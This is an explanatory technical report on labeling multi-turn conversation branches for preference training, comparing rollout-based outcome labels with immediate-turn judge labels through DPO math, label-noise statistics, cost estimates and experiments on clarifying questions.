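# Labeling conversation branches by rollout outcome or by immediate-turn judgment

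## What it means to label a branch of a conversation

Preference training is one stage in building a conversational AI system. A language model first learns to continue text from very large collections of writing, and then usually learns from examples of good replies. In preference training, developers give it pairs of replies to the same conversation, with the better reply in each pair labeled, and adjust the model to make replies like the better one more likely. People or other models can assign the labels.

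A reply is easiest to label when it stands alone. If someone asks for the capital of Peru, the answer is either right or wrong. A reply in the middle of a longer conversation is harder to judge because it changes what the user will write next. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on extended dialogue with language models, treats each assistant turn as a step that moves the conversation into a new state, from which the user's next message comes. On this view, the quality of a turn depends on both its immediate helpfulness and its effect on later turns.

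### How a preference pair becomes a training signal

To make a preference pair, a developer stops a conversation just before the assistant speaks. The conversation up to that point is the prefix. The model writes two or more candidate replies to the prefix, and each reply opens a branch, meaning one possible continuation of the conversation. These replies are the divergent turns, since the branches first differ there. One divergent turn is labeled "chosen" and another "rejected". The pair consists of the prefix and these two replies. Later turns may help decide the labels, but they are not part of the pair.

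The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes two steps. Developers train a separate reward model to predict which reply people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to push the dialogue model toward replies with a high predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimizes this loss:

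$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prefix, *y_w* the chosen turn and *y_l* the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model (normally a copy from before this stage), and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *s(y)* compares how likely the model in training is to write a reply with how likely the reference model is to write it, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. The loss falls when *s* rises more for the chosen turn than for the rejected one.

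Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that every reply has a hidden reward *r*, and that a labeler prefers one reply to another with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model. They then work out which model best balances reward against closeness to the reference. For that model, the reward of a reply equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prefix. The two replies must share a prefix so that this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which avoids having to compute it. Li and colleagues describe how the term fails to cancel in comparisons of whole multi-turn trajectories, which then need a modified loss.

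DPO takes the label as given, so swapping "chosen" and "rejected" on the same two texts pushes the model in the opposite direction. The loss also leaves out the margin, the difference between the two branches' scores, so it treats a small margin and a large one the same way. The weight of each pair in an update does vary. At the start, when the model still equals its frozen copy, every pair has a weight of one half. After that, a pair's weight increases the more the reward implied by the current model favors the rejected reply. The weight is about 0.88 if that reward favors the rejected reply by 2, and about 0.12 if it favors the chosen reply by 2. This weighting is sensible as long as the labels are right, but when a label is wrong and the model already ranks the two replies correctly, the wrong label gets a heavy weight. A labeler that consistently prefers the wrong kind of reply will therefore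 pass that preference on to the model, and the training will appear to have gone well.

### Rollouts to the end of the conversation

One way to label a branch is to simulate its continuation, with a model playing the user, and base the label on how the conversation ends. This simulated continuation is called a rollout.

1. Append one divergent turn to the prefix.
2. Sample the user's reply from the model that plays the user. This model has a goal that the assistant cannot see.
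3. Sample the assistant's next turn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the conversation ends or reaches a turn limit.
5. Score the finished conversation against the user's goal.
6. Run the whole thing several times from the same divergent turn and average the scores.

The developer does the same for the other divergent turn, then assigns an outcome label by marking the turn with the higher average as chosen.

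The average estimates the branch value: the expected final score of a conversation from a given divergent turn on, if the assistant then follows a stated policy. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, a method for training assistants that work with users on documents, code and mathematics, define essentially this quantity. In their notation, slightly simplified,

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

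where *h* is the prefix, *m* the assistant's turn, *g* the user's goal and *f* the rest of the conversation, which differs from one rollout to the next. Their score *R\** compares the final solution with a reference solution, subtracts a capped penalty for length, and adds a mark from a model judge for how engaging the conversation was. GPT-4o-mini plays the user.

A branch's value depends on the assistant's policy. A clarifying question has a high branch value only if the assistant uses the answer, so the same question can be worth asking for one model but not for another. The value also depends on the simulated users. In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) trained a model for motivational interviewing, a counseling style that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. They used 96 virtual patient profiles that varied in traits such as age, problem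 (smoking or obesity) and willingness to cooperate. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the simulated client to become harder to coach as the coach improved, so the same coaching turn can have a different branch value from one round of training to the next.

Rollouts take a lot of compute. A rollout of five further exchanges takes ten model calls before anything is scored, and the closer the two branches are in expected score, the more rollouts a reliable label needs.

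### Judgments of the turn itself

An immediate-turn judgment skips all of this. The judge reads the prefix and the divergent turns, and nothing after them.

When the judge is a language model, the developer prompts it with the conversation so far and the candidate turns, asks which candidate is better, and records the answer as the label. A typical prompt, from *Amulet* (2025), a paper on juries of language models, contains the whole dialogue with two versions of the last assistant turn, along with instructions to consider all earlier turns and disregard length. A reward model instead gives each reply a score based on the conversation so far, and the reply with the higher score is labeled as chosen. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) used the reward model Starling-RM-7B-alpha for comparison, which was trained on more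 than 3.8 million preferences between single turns.

Human annotators follow much the same steps. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models. At each step the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Workers who were trying to provoke bad behavior picked the more harmful reply instead, so those conversations got progressively worse, which Bai and colleagues suspected caused problems in training. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) describes a similar routine for comparing two chatbots, in which workers also had to justify each choice in writing. One question was which reply the worker "would prefer in a long conversation", which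 may prompt workers to predict how the conversation would go.

Both kinds of judge estimate a turn's apparent quality, meaning how good it looks to a reader who has not seen what follows. A judge can guess what will follow, but the procedure does not test the guess. In the crowdworker routine, nobody answers the rejected reply, so nobody learns how that conversation would have gone. Long and colleagues give an example from health coaching. An open question may get only a moderate score from a judge but lead the client to talk about wanting to change, which gives the coach much better material for the next few turns.

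Turn-by-turn ranking became the usual practice for reasons largely unrelated to whether apparent quality is the right target. It is cheap, and it yields a label at every step of a conversation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that relative judgments are often easier to collect from people than expert demonstrations, and the standard setup they inherited includes a prompt and two completions but not what happens afterwards. Early work on language models also concentrated on isolated prompts, as Li and colleagues recount, and for those the two kinds of label can differ much less. To see how conversations really turn out, a developer would have to pay people to continue every branch several times, which Wu and colleagues dismiss as "costly and impractical". Simulated users make this affordable, but the developer then has to trust the simulation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that turn-by-turn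 ranking has favored answers that are complete but presumptuous.

### The football question, a constructed example

Suppose a user writes, "When does the football season start?" without saying which football. The assistant produces two candidate turns. Branch A begins with a full answer for American football, including the date of the opening game. Branch B begins by asking whether the user means American football or soccer.

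A model judge reads the two turns and prefers A because it is a complete, clearly written answer and B contains no information about any season. The immediate-turn judgment therefore labels A as chosen and B as rejected.

Suppose we now play each branch forward ten times, with five simulated users who want the American season and five who want soccer. The need counts as met if the user leaves with the correct date for the sport they meant. In branch A, the five American football fans get the right date, but the five soccer fans either take the wrong date or give up, so the need is met in 5 of 10 rollouts. In branch B, the assistant gets the user's answer and replies with the matching date in nine conversations but misreads the answer in the tenth, so the need is met in 9 of 10. The outcome label is therefore B chosen and A rejected, with a measured margin of 0.4.

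The two labels produce opposite training pairs from the same prefix and the same two replies. At the start of DPO training, the gradient for either pair has a weight of one half, so the two gradients are equal in size and opposite in direction.

The numbers are invented, but the ambiguity is real. When Zhang and colleagues asked several commercial systems "Who is the highest paid football player?" in May 2024, GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, Gemini named the NFL quarterback Joe Burrow, and neither asked which sport was meant. Which reply is better also depends on what users usually mean. If nine in ten wanted the American season, A would also meet the need nine times in ten, and one exchange sooner. The judge would then have been right to prefer A over B.

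### Forms in between

A good many labels in the research literature are neither a pure judgment of the turn nor a rollout to the end.

The most common compromise is a short look-ahead. The developer simulates a fixed number of turns after the divergent turn, called the look-ahead depth, and scores the branch there, whether or not the conversation has ended. In the procedure of Baruch and colleagues, the assistant samples several replies, each branch runs forward for a set number of steps, and an evaluator scores the results. The best and worst replies form a pair, and the process repeats from the best reply. They compared a depth of 5 with a depth of 0, where the label is an immediate-turn judgment by the same evaluator. They also discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1, which is one way to compensate for the missing margin in the DPO loss. Wu and colleagues tried windows of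 one, two and three turns. A short look-ahead estimates the branch value well when the state of the conversation at the cut-off is a good guide to how it ends. One exchange is enough for the football question, but five steps may not be enough in counseling, where a remark may take a dozen turns to have an effect.

In another form of rollout labeling, a model judge reads the whole simulated conversation and scores it. Baruch and colleagues use this method because a counseling session has no answer key. GPT-3.5 fills in two questionnaires, one on satisfaction with the session and one on the relationship between counselor and patient, and the average is the score. The same model, under a different prompt, also plays the patient. This label reflects consequences, but it still depends on a model's opinion, and averaging over more rollouts doesn't remove that model's systematic errors.

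Long and colleagues combine the two approaches at each turn. Their model judge scores every coaching turn in a tree of simulated conversations from 1 to 5 on three qualities, one of them empathy. They then add the average value of the turn's continuations, reduced by a discount factor, to its own score. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a single quality, a question that scores 3 and has continuations averaging 5 totals 7.5, while a smoother reply that scores 4 but has continuations averaging 3 totals 6.7. The total counts good behavior throughout the conversation, which is what Long and colleagues want from a coach, so it is not the expected result of the session.

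Finally, a person can judge after seeing the outcome. Zhang and colleagues propose that several annotators each answer the assistant's clarifying question according to what they meant by the request, then read its final output. The annotators rank the candidate first turns by whether that output matched what they wanted. The turn that satisfies the most annotators is labeled as chosen, and a tie goes to the direct answer so that the model does not learn to ask needless questions. In their own experiments, they replaced the annotators with simulated users, whose expected answers came from datasets in which several people had answered the same question.

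## What statistics says about noise, margins and cost

To assign an outcome label, a developer estimates each branch's value by averaging the scores of as many rollouts as the budget allows. Chance can put two of these averages in the wrong order. How often that happens depends on the number of rollouts and the true margin between the branches.

### How often chance reverses a label

In the simplest case, each rollout either meets the user's goal or fails, and a branch's value is its probability of success. Suppose branch A succeeds 60% of the time and branch B 50%, so A is the better branch. With one rollout each, A succeeds and B fails in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases, and the label is right. B succeeds and A fails in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of cases, and the label is wrong. In the other 50%, both succeed or both fail, and the rollouts give no reason to prefer either branch.

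Now let each branch have *K* rollouts. The measured success rate of a branch with true rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*, and the variances of the two branches add when the rollouts are independent. For all but the smallest *K*, the measured margin follows roughly a normal distribution centered on the true margin. This gives

$$P(\text{right label}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{(p_A - p_B)\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}}\right)$$

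where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. For 95% correct labels, the expression in brackets has to reach 1.645, so

$$K \approx 1.645^2 \times \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

This comes to about 133 rollouts per branch for rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and about 14 for rates of 0.75 and 0.45.

The number of rollouts needed is proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number. A margin of 0.01 near 50% would take about 13,500 rollouts per branch. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a 1990s paper that reappeared online in 2025, Tesauro and Galperin (2025) chose backgammon moves by playing each candidate out many times with a fixed player. A typical position has about 20 legal moves, and their expected values often differ by around 0.01 points, so they estimated that they needed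 10,000 trials or more per candidate.

Small margins are probably common in conversation too, though the evidence comes from mathematics and network repair. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimated a model's chance of solving a mathematics problem before and after each step of its reasoning, and most steps barely changed that chance. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) describes a similar test on agents that repair computer networks. The agent restarted four times from the state before an action and four times from the state after it, and the two success rates were identical for 75 of 102 actions. Four restarts from each state cannot show a difference smaller than 0.25, so some of those 75 actions may have had small effects that the test missed. A well-timed clarifying question can have a large margin, as in the football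 example, but an ordinary turn in the middle of a long conversation probably does not.

### Rollouts against a single judge call

Suppose ten assistant turns remain after the branches split, and each turn takes two generations, one for the assistant and one for the simulated user. At 133 rollouts per branch, comparing one pair of branches takes 2 × 133 × 10 × 2 = 5,320 generations, not counting scoring. An immediate-turn judgment takes one call.

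The table shows the results with fewer rollouts. It treats ties as settled by a coin toss. Rows up to 8 rollouts use exact binomial counts, and the rest use the normal approximation.

| Rollouts per branch | Generations per pair | Right labels at rates 0.6 and 0.5 | Right labels at rates 0.75 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55% | 65% |
| 2 | 80 | 58% | 72% |
| 8 | 320 | 65% | 89% |
| 14 | 560 | 70% | 96% |
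| 133 | 5,320 | 95% | over 99.9% |

A judge that picks the better branch in 70% of such pairs is therefore about as accurate as 14 rollouts per branch at the small margin and about 2 at the large one. With fewer rollouts, the developer runs up to 560 generations at the small margin, or 80 at the large one, for a label no better than one judge call would give. Beyond those counts, rollouts are more accurate than the judge, and each increase in their number improves the label further. Asking the same judge again helps much less, because a judge that misreads a pair once will usually misread it the same way again.

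A judge's accuracy may differ between the two margins. Judging is easier when the better branch also reads better, but a large difference in branch value doesn't guarantee that. In the football example, the margin was 0.4 and the judge still picked the wrong turn.

### The trap in filtering by observed margin

Labels on close pairs are the least reliable, so a developer can discard pairs whose scores are close, as Baruch and colleagues do with their threshold of 0.1. But the developer can only filter on the measured margin, which contains the same noise as the label.

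If two branches both succeed exactly half the time, their true margin is zero, and any label that prefers one is wrong. But with eight rollouts per branch, about 45% of such pairs will have success counts that differ by two or more, which is a measured margin of at least 0.25. A filter set at 0.25 keeps all of these pairs, and their margins make the labels look reliable.

The same filter keeps 49% of pairs with true rates of 0.6 and 0.5, so it hardly distinguishes a small real margin from none. Label accuracy rises from 65% to 75% among the pairs it keeps, but their observed gaps are all at least two and a half times the true gap. The filter works well at true rates of 0.75 and 0.45, where it keeps 71% of pairs and 97% of their labels are right.

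If most prefixes in a dataset offer branches of nearly equal value, the pairs that survive selection will be mostly noise. Running fresh rollouts on those pairs takes little compute and can check for this, because the new scores played no part in the selection. A pair of equal branches that survived the first time has only about a 23% chance of showing the same gap in the same direction again.

### What flipped labels do to DPO

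The effect of wrong labels on training depends on whether they are random. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyzes the random case, in which each label has the same probability ε of being reversed. If an accurate labeler would choose reply A over reply B 95% of the time and ε = 0.2, A will be labeled the better reply in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of cases.

DPO fits its model to these frequencies, so it learns the log-odds of the preference, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which equals β times the difference between *s* for the two replies. The log-odds fall from 2.94 at 95% to 1.21 at 77%. Strong preferences shrink the most, because with 20% flips the learned log-odds can never exceed 1.39, however strong the true preference is. As long as ε is below one half, random flips shrink the log-odds without changing their sign, so the model still learns to prefer the right reply,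 but less strongly.

With outcome labels, the strength of the preference DPO learns depends on how many rollouts the developer runs. Over many similar pairs of branches with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, one rollout per branch with ties split evenly produces a 55% preference for the better branch, or log-odds of 0.20. With 133 rollouts per branch, the log-odds are 2.94. DPO would learn a preference about fifteen times as strong from the same branches.

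Randomly flipped labels do measurable damage in real training runs. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) used plain DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 preference pairs after reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A reward model then compared its replies with those of the same model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate would mean they were equally good. The models trained on flipped labels won 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% of comparisons as the share of flips increased. These noise levels are realistic for ordinary preference data. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on another noise-resistant method, cites studies that put noise at 20–40% for both human and model annotators.

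Several methods try to undo the flips, and the simplest apply one correction to every pair. Conservative DPO mixes the loss for each label with a small share of the loss for the opposite label. Chowdhury and colleagues subtract that share instead and rescale, so that the average loss over random flips equals the loss on clean labels:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label as given}) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label reversed})}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

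When Luo and colleagues gave both methods the true flip rate, the subtracting version recovered part of the lost win rate, reaching 46.6% at 20% flips, while conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO, at 36.6%. In *CompassDPO* (2026), however, both corrections slowed the decline on a safety dataset. The value of a uniform correction seems to depend on the data.

Other methods estimate the reliability of each pair. *RE-PO* addresses the problem that standard training treats every label as equally reliable, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) builds a separate flip probability for each pair into the loss. This suits outcome labels well because their flip rate depends on the margin. At 14 rollouts per branch, the rate is about 30% at the small margin and 4% at the large one, so a single average rate would correct the small-margin pairs too little and the large-margin pairs too much. A developer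 who runs rollouts also knows *K* and can estimate the margin, though the estimate is inflated for pairs that passed a filter.

Luo and colleagues' method gives less weight to pairs that the model confidently contradicts, and can reverse them. Its win rate was between 53.4% and 55.1% at every flip rate. PLC-DPO, another per-pair method, did equally well, but its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no flips were added, so the win rates don't show that the gains came from finding wrong labels.

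Any such method is also limited when it has only one label per pair. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, the chance of misjudging whether a label has been flipped is at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), even when the true log-odds *d* are known exactly. For a true preference of 60%, the error rate is at least 40%. A single label from an annotator can't get past this limit, but a developer with a simulator can draw more rollouts for the doubtful pair.

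Whether those extra rollouts are worth buying is less obvious than it looks. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for a simple log-linear policy trained with their corrected loss, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is now the number of parameters and *n* the number of pairs. The quantity to make large is (1 − 2ε)√*n*. Suppose a developer has 266 rollouts to spend at rates of 0.6 and 0.5. Spent on a single pair, they give a 95% reliable label and a value of 0.9. Spent on 133 pairs with one rollout per branch, about half the pairs tie and drop out, and about 66 remain with 40% of the labels wrong. The value is then about 1.6. By this measure, many poor labels are worth more than one good one.

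*Playpen* (2025), an environment for training models on dialogue games, takes its DPO pairs from this end of the range. It pairs turns from a successful game with turns from a failed or aborted one with the same context. But the bound assumes random label flips at a known rate, and plain DPO does not correct for them. The extra pairs also need to train the same behavior, because errors across a hundred unrelated conversations with one rollout each would not average out as well.

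### Errors that point the same way

More labels average out a judge's random errors but not a consistent bias. Suppose two judges are each right on 70% of all pairs. The first is right 70% of the time on every kind of pair, so DPO trained on its labels learns the correct direction everywhere, with log-odds of 0.85. The second is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 10% of the time on the rest, perhaps those where a clarifying question competes with a full answer. DPO then learns log-odds of +2.20 on the first group and −2.20 on the second, and more labels from this judge only reinforce the wrong preference. The break-even figures above apply only to the first judge. On the clarifying-question pairs, even a single rollout per branch gives more accurate labels than the second judge.

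Rollouts can go wrong in the same way when the simulated users are unrealistic. Suppose a direct answer succeeds 60% of the time with real users and a clarifying question 50%, but the simulated users answer questions so helpfully that the clarifying question succeeds 65% of the time with them. The outcome label is then wrong in about 61% of cases at 14 rollouts per branch and about 80% at 133, because the extra rollouts give a more precise estimate of success with simulated users, not real ones.

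Experiments and simulations support the distinction. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) starts from the finding that an attacker who picks which labels to flip can steer DPO toward a policy they choose. A biased judge's errors also fall on a particular kind of pair, though they aren't adversarial. In simulations of plain DPO by Luo and colleagues, the angle between the fitted and true preference directions was 0.59 when flips were tied to an irrelevant feature of the replies and 0.38 when they were random. The best correction reduced the 0.59 only to 0.57, compared with 0.15 for training on clean labels, although robust losses did reduce the overall estimation error.

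### Why better branch values make better conversations

So far this report has assumed that the branch value is the right target. The justification comes from a classical result in reinforcement learning, which Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026) use in *Iterative Policy Optimization* to reduce learning whole conversations to learning single turns.

Let π be the current assistant and π′ a retrained one. Let *Q*^π(*s*, *a*) be the branch value of reply *a* to prefix *s* when π writes every later turn, and let *V*^π(*s*) be the expected result if π also writes the reply to *s*. Suppose that, at every prefix, the replies of π′ have on average at least as high a *Q*^π as the replies of π.

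Let π′ write only the first turn and π all the others. By assumption the expected result is no worse than before. Then let π′ write the first two turns. Wherever the first turn has led, the assumption applies again, so the result is no worse than with one turn. Repeating this until π′ writes every turn shows that the new assistant's conversations go at least as well as the old one's. Jiang and colleagues prove it in one line, by adding up the gains at each turn:

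$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t}\,\big(Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Δ is the expected result with π′ minus the expected result with π. The average is over conversations that π′ generates, with prefix *s_t* and reply *a_t* at turn *t*. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later results less weight. If there is no loss at any prefix, there is no loss in total.

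Once *Q*^π is known, ordinary single-turn training can improve the assistant without further simulation. But the theorem requires that the branch values are exact, that users behave as before, and that the improvement holds at every prefix the new assistant reaches, including ones the old assistant rarely reached. DPO on branch pairs has a further limitation. Its loss fixes only the relative likelihood of the two replies in a pair, so probability can drift to a third, unlabeled reply.

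Jiang and colleagues also show that if every branch value is off by at most *e*, the new assistant can be worse by up to 2*e*/(1 − γ). With their discount factor γ of 0.9 and an error of 0.05, that allows a drop of 1.0, the entire range of a pass/fail score. Real errors partly cancel, so this is pessimistic, but the guarantee is of little use unless the estimates are very accurate.

This argument supports immediate-turn judgment only if the judge happens to rank replies in the order of their branch values. Otherwise, training raises the judge's score for each turn, with no guarantee that a higher total serves the user's goal. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) warn in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that judging intermediate turns "could lead to destructive biases". In one of their examples, a seller's opening price seems too high and looks like a mistake,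 but the negotiation settles at a higher price than a modest opening would have brought.

The experimental support for training on long-horizon outcomes is moderate. Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six negotiation games against a fixed copy of the original model. They compared their method with a myopic version that optimized each turn's immediate reward, and scored both by discounted result on unseen scenarios, averaged over three runs. The long-horizon version scored 0.70 against 0.58 at dividing a pool of items, 0.65 against 0.55 at negotiating project terms and 0.35 against 0.28 at agreeing on a job offer. The two were nearly tied at haggling over a sale price, where the long-horizon version scored 0.55 against 0.54, and at sharing camping supplies, where it scored 0.45 against 0.46. The immediate reward in these games is zero until a deal closes, so the myopic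 version is closer to a judge that rewards only closing a deal now than to one that rates a turn's quality.

### Why outcome labels go out of date

The theorem uses the branch values of π to compare π′ with π. After training, the assistant follows π′, so those values no longer describe it.

Suppose an assistant tends to ignore the replies to its questions, so a clarifying question succeeds 45% of the time and a direct answer 60%. The rollouts correctly label the direct answer as chosen. If later training teaches the assistant to use the replies, the question might succeed 80% of the time, and those labels would be backwards. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* notes that rollout values for repair agents also depend on whether the particular agent can recover from an action.

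The quality of the player also limits how good the labels can be. On a test set of 800 backgammon positions, Tesauro and Galperin found that rollouts cut a random player's average loss per move from 0.330 to 0.131 points. They estimated that the world's best human players lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move. Rollouts by a weak player help find better moves, but they favor the moves that are best if a weak player finishes the game.

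The remedy is to repeat the cycle. In each of four rounds, Jiang and colleagues collect new conversations from the current assistant and re-estimate the branch values. They chose not to estimate the values of the best possible assistant directly, because taking many improvement steps on one batch of data pushes the model toward replies that the data doesn't cover. Reusing conversations from an earlier assistant is possible but requires statistical corrections that they describe as more complex.

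Immediate-turn judgments don't depend on what the assistant would have done next, so a developer can collect them once and reuse them for another model. A cost comparison should therefore count the 5,320 generations for rollout labels as a recurring expense.

### Ways to spend fewer rollouts

Developers can reduce the number of rollouts they need by using the same simulated users, with the same hidden goals and temperaments, in both branches. Some of the luck then cancels when they subtract one branch's score from the other's. This is the method of common random numbers. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance. If results in the two branches have a correlation of 0.5, the number of rollouts needed at rates of 0.6 and 0.5 falls from 133 to about 67.

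Reusing the language model's random seed probably adds little, because the two conversations contain different words from the divergent turn on, and the same seed then leads to unrelated choices. Most of the benefit comes from giving both branches the same user. But if the branches suit opposite users, sharing users makes the comparison noisier. For example, if one branch answers for American football and the other for soccer, each user who makes one branch succeed makes the other fail, and this negative correlation raises the variance of the measured difference between them. A fixed mix of users is safer in that case. The football example used five fans of each sport, so branch A succeeded in exactly 5 of 10 rollouts. With ten users drawn at random from an evenly split population, its measured success rate would have had a standard deviation of 0.16.

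Another option is to choose which branch gets the next rollout as results come in. With only two branches, this gains almost nothing. *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* (2023) describes the strategy of giving each option a fixed share of the rollouts and picking the one with the higher average. Under the normal approximation, the ideal shares at both pairs of rates used here are so close to equal that using them instead of an equal split reduces the number of rollouts needed by less than 1%.

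Stopping early reduces the number of rollouts most, because a pair with a large margin needs 14 per branch, a close pair needs 133, and the margin isn't known in advance. Tesauro and Galperin watched the running totals and dropped any move that was very unlikely to turn out best, along with any move so close to the leader that the choice hardly mattered. This cut the trials for one decision from hundreds of thousands to tens of thousands. The second rule suits preference data particularly well, because it is better to discard a pair that close than to label it.

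Stopping as soon as the gap looks large has the same problem as the margin filter, so the stopping rule has to allow for repeated looks, which takes more samples. *On the Complexity of A/B Testing* (2014) gives the general rule that the number of samples grows with the logarithm of one over the permitted error rate. For pass/fail options, *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) proves that sampling until a set confidence is reached is strictly harder than making the best use of a number of samples fixed in advance.

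Tree search spreads simulations over many branches at several turns. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) uses it to decide which language model should write each turn of a dialogue, with a formula that gives weight both to a choice's estimated value and to how rarely the search has tried it. The search finds good turns efficiently but seldom visits poor ones, so the rejected half of a preference pair would have a less reliable score than the chosen half.

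Truncation shortens each rollout instead. Simulating three turns rather than ten reduces the 5,320 generations to 1,596, and a graded score after a few turns also varies less than a pass/fail result at the end. Tesauro and Galperin played 7 or 11 moves ahead and then used a neural network's estimate of the position. This was at least ten times faster, which let them use a much stronger player. With the stronger of two networks they tried, the average loss fell from 0.0120 to 0.0018, though they were wary of that figure because the same network had produced the reference scores.

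Cutting a rollout short introduces bias, because an estimate at the cut-off replaces the actual outcome. In dialogue, that estimate usually comes from a model judge, so the label is still subject to the judge's errors, just a few turns later. Simulating more turns does not always help. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a framework for evaluating how engaging chatbots are, scores based only on the last simulated turn had an F1, a standard measure of classification accuracy, of 83.5% after three turns but 57.5% after eight. By default, the framework averages the scores over three or four turns.

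Training can also avoid branching. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes training on clarification dialogues in which the assistant plays four complete conversations from the same start. Each conversation's score relative to the group sets the update for all of its turns, so four rollouts cover a whole conversation. But if a conversation contains one useful question and one redundant one, both get the same reward, and if all four scores match, the group provides no training signal.

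A value model, which learns to predict branch values from past conversations, could save the most generations. Jiang and colleagues record complete conversations with the current assistant, attach the discounted final result to every assistant turn, and train a model to predict that number from the prefix and the turn. The value model then scores new candidate turns with no further simulation. Each training round used 400 conversations. At ten exchanges each, that would be 8,000 generations, about one and a half times as many as a single 95% reliable label requires at the small margin. Most prefixes have only one recorded result, so the method relies on the model to average over similar situations.

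Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the value networks standard reinforcement learning trains for mathematical reasoning barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. Preference labels require this kind of ranking, so the result is a reason for caution. Replacing the networks with fresh rollouts from each intermediate step gave better results in as little as a third of the wall-clock time, even though each training step usually took longer. Ranking whole dialogue turns may be easier for a value model than ranking steps in a proof, and the negotiation results suggest that it can work, but Jiang and colleagues measured the trained assistant rather than the accuracy of the rankings. A developer could measure that accuracy by running full rollouts on a random sample of pairs.

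A value model also learns only from what the assistant has tried. If the assistant almost always answers directly, the training data contains few clarifying questions, and the model's scores for them are unreliable. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting some data with deliberately varied prompts, though data from a different policy requires corrections. They also found that the starting assistant has to succeed occasionally, since one that walks away from every negotiation produces only zeros to learn from.

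## Training experiments on clarifying questions

Researchers have compared the two kinds of label most directly on clarifying questions. One further exchange usually shows whether a question helped, so it is practical to label tens of thousands of prompts by outcome. When the user asks a factual question, developers can also check the final reply against a known answer, without a judge. In the cleanest of these experiments, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly trained the same models on the same candidate replies, changing only the source of the labels.

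### One set of questions, three labelers

The data came from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google queries for which up to five annotators each found an answer in Wikipedia. Queries that the annotators understood differently have several accepted answers. Zhang and colleagues turned each accepted answer into a simulated user who wants only that answer.

The experiments started from the base versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Gemma (7 billion), because the instruction-tuned versions had already been trained on all of NQ-Open. Supervised tuning on 8,000 questions written by GPT-4 taught each model to ask clarifying questions. Preference training then used 64,584 other queries.

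1. The tuned model writes six clarifying questions for a query, one by taking its most probable output and five by random sampling.
2. For each question, a model trained to play the user reads the query, the question and the answer this user wants, and writes a reply.
3. A separate answering model reads the query, the question and the reply, and gives a short answer.
4. The question's score is the share of simulated users whose answer matches exactly.
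5. Pairs of questions with different scores become preference pairs for DPO.

Zhang and colleagues call these labels double-turn preferences because they are assigned after the assistant's second turn. For example, when given the query "When did the queen became queen of england?", their trained Llama 2 model asked which queen the user meant. Three simulated users named Victoria, Elizabeth II and Anne, and the answering model gave the expected dates for Victoria and Elizabeth II. For Anne it gave 8 March 1702, the day she took the throne, but the dataset's answer was 1 May 1707, when England and Scotland united. The question would therefore score two thirds, while a direct answer with a single date could score at most one third.

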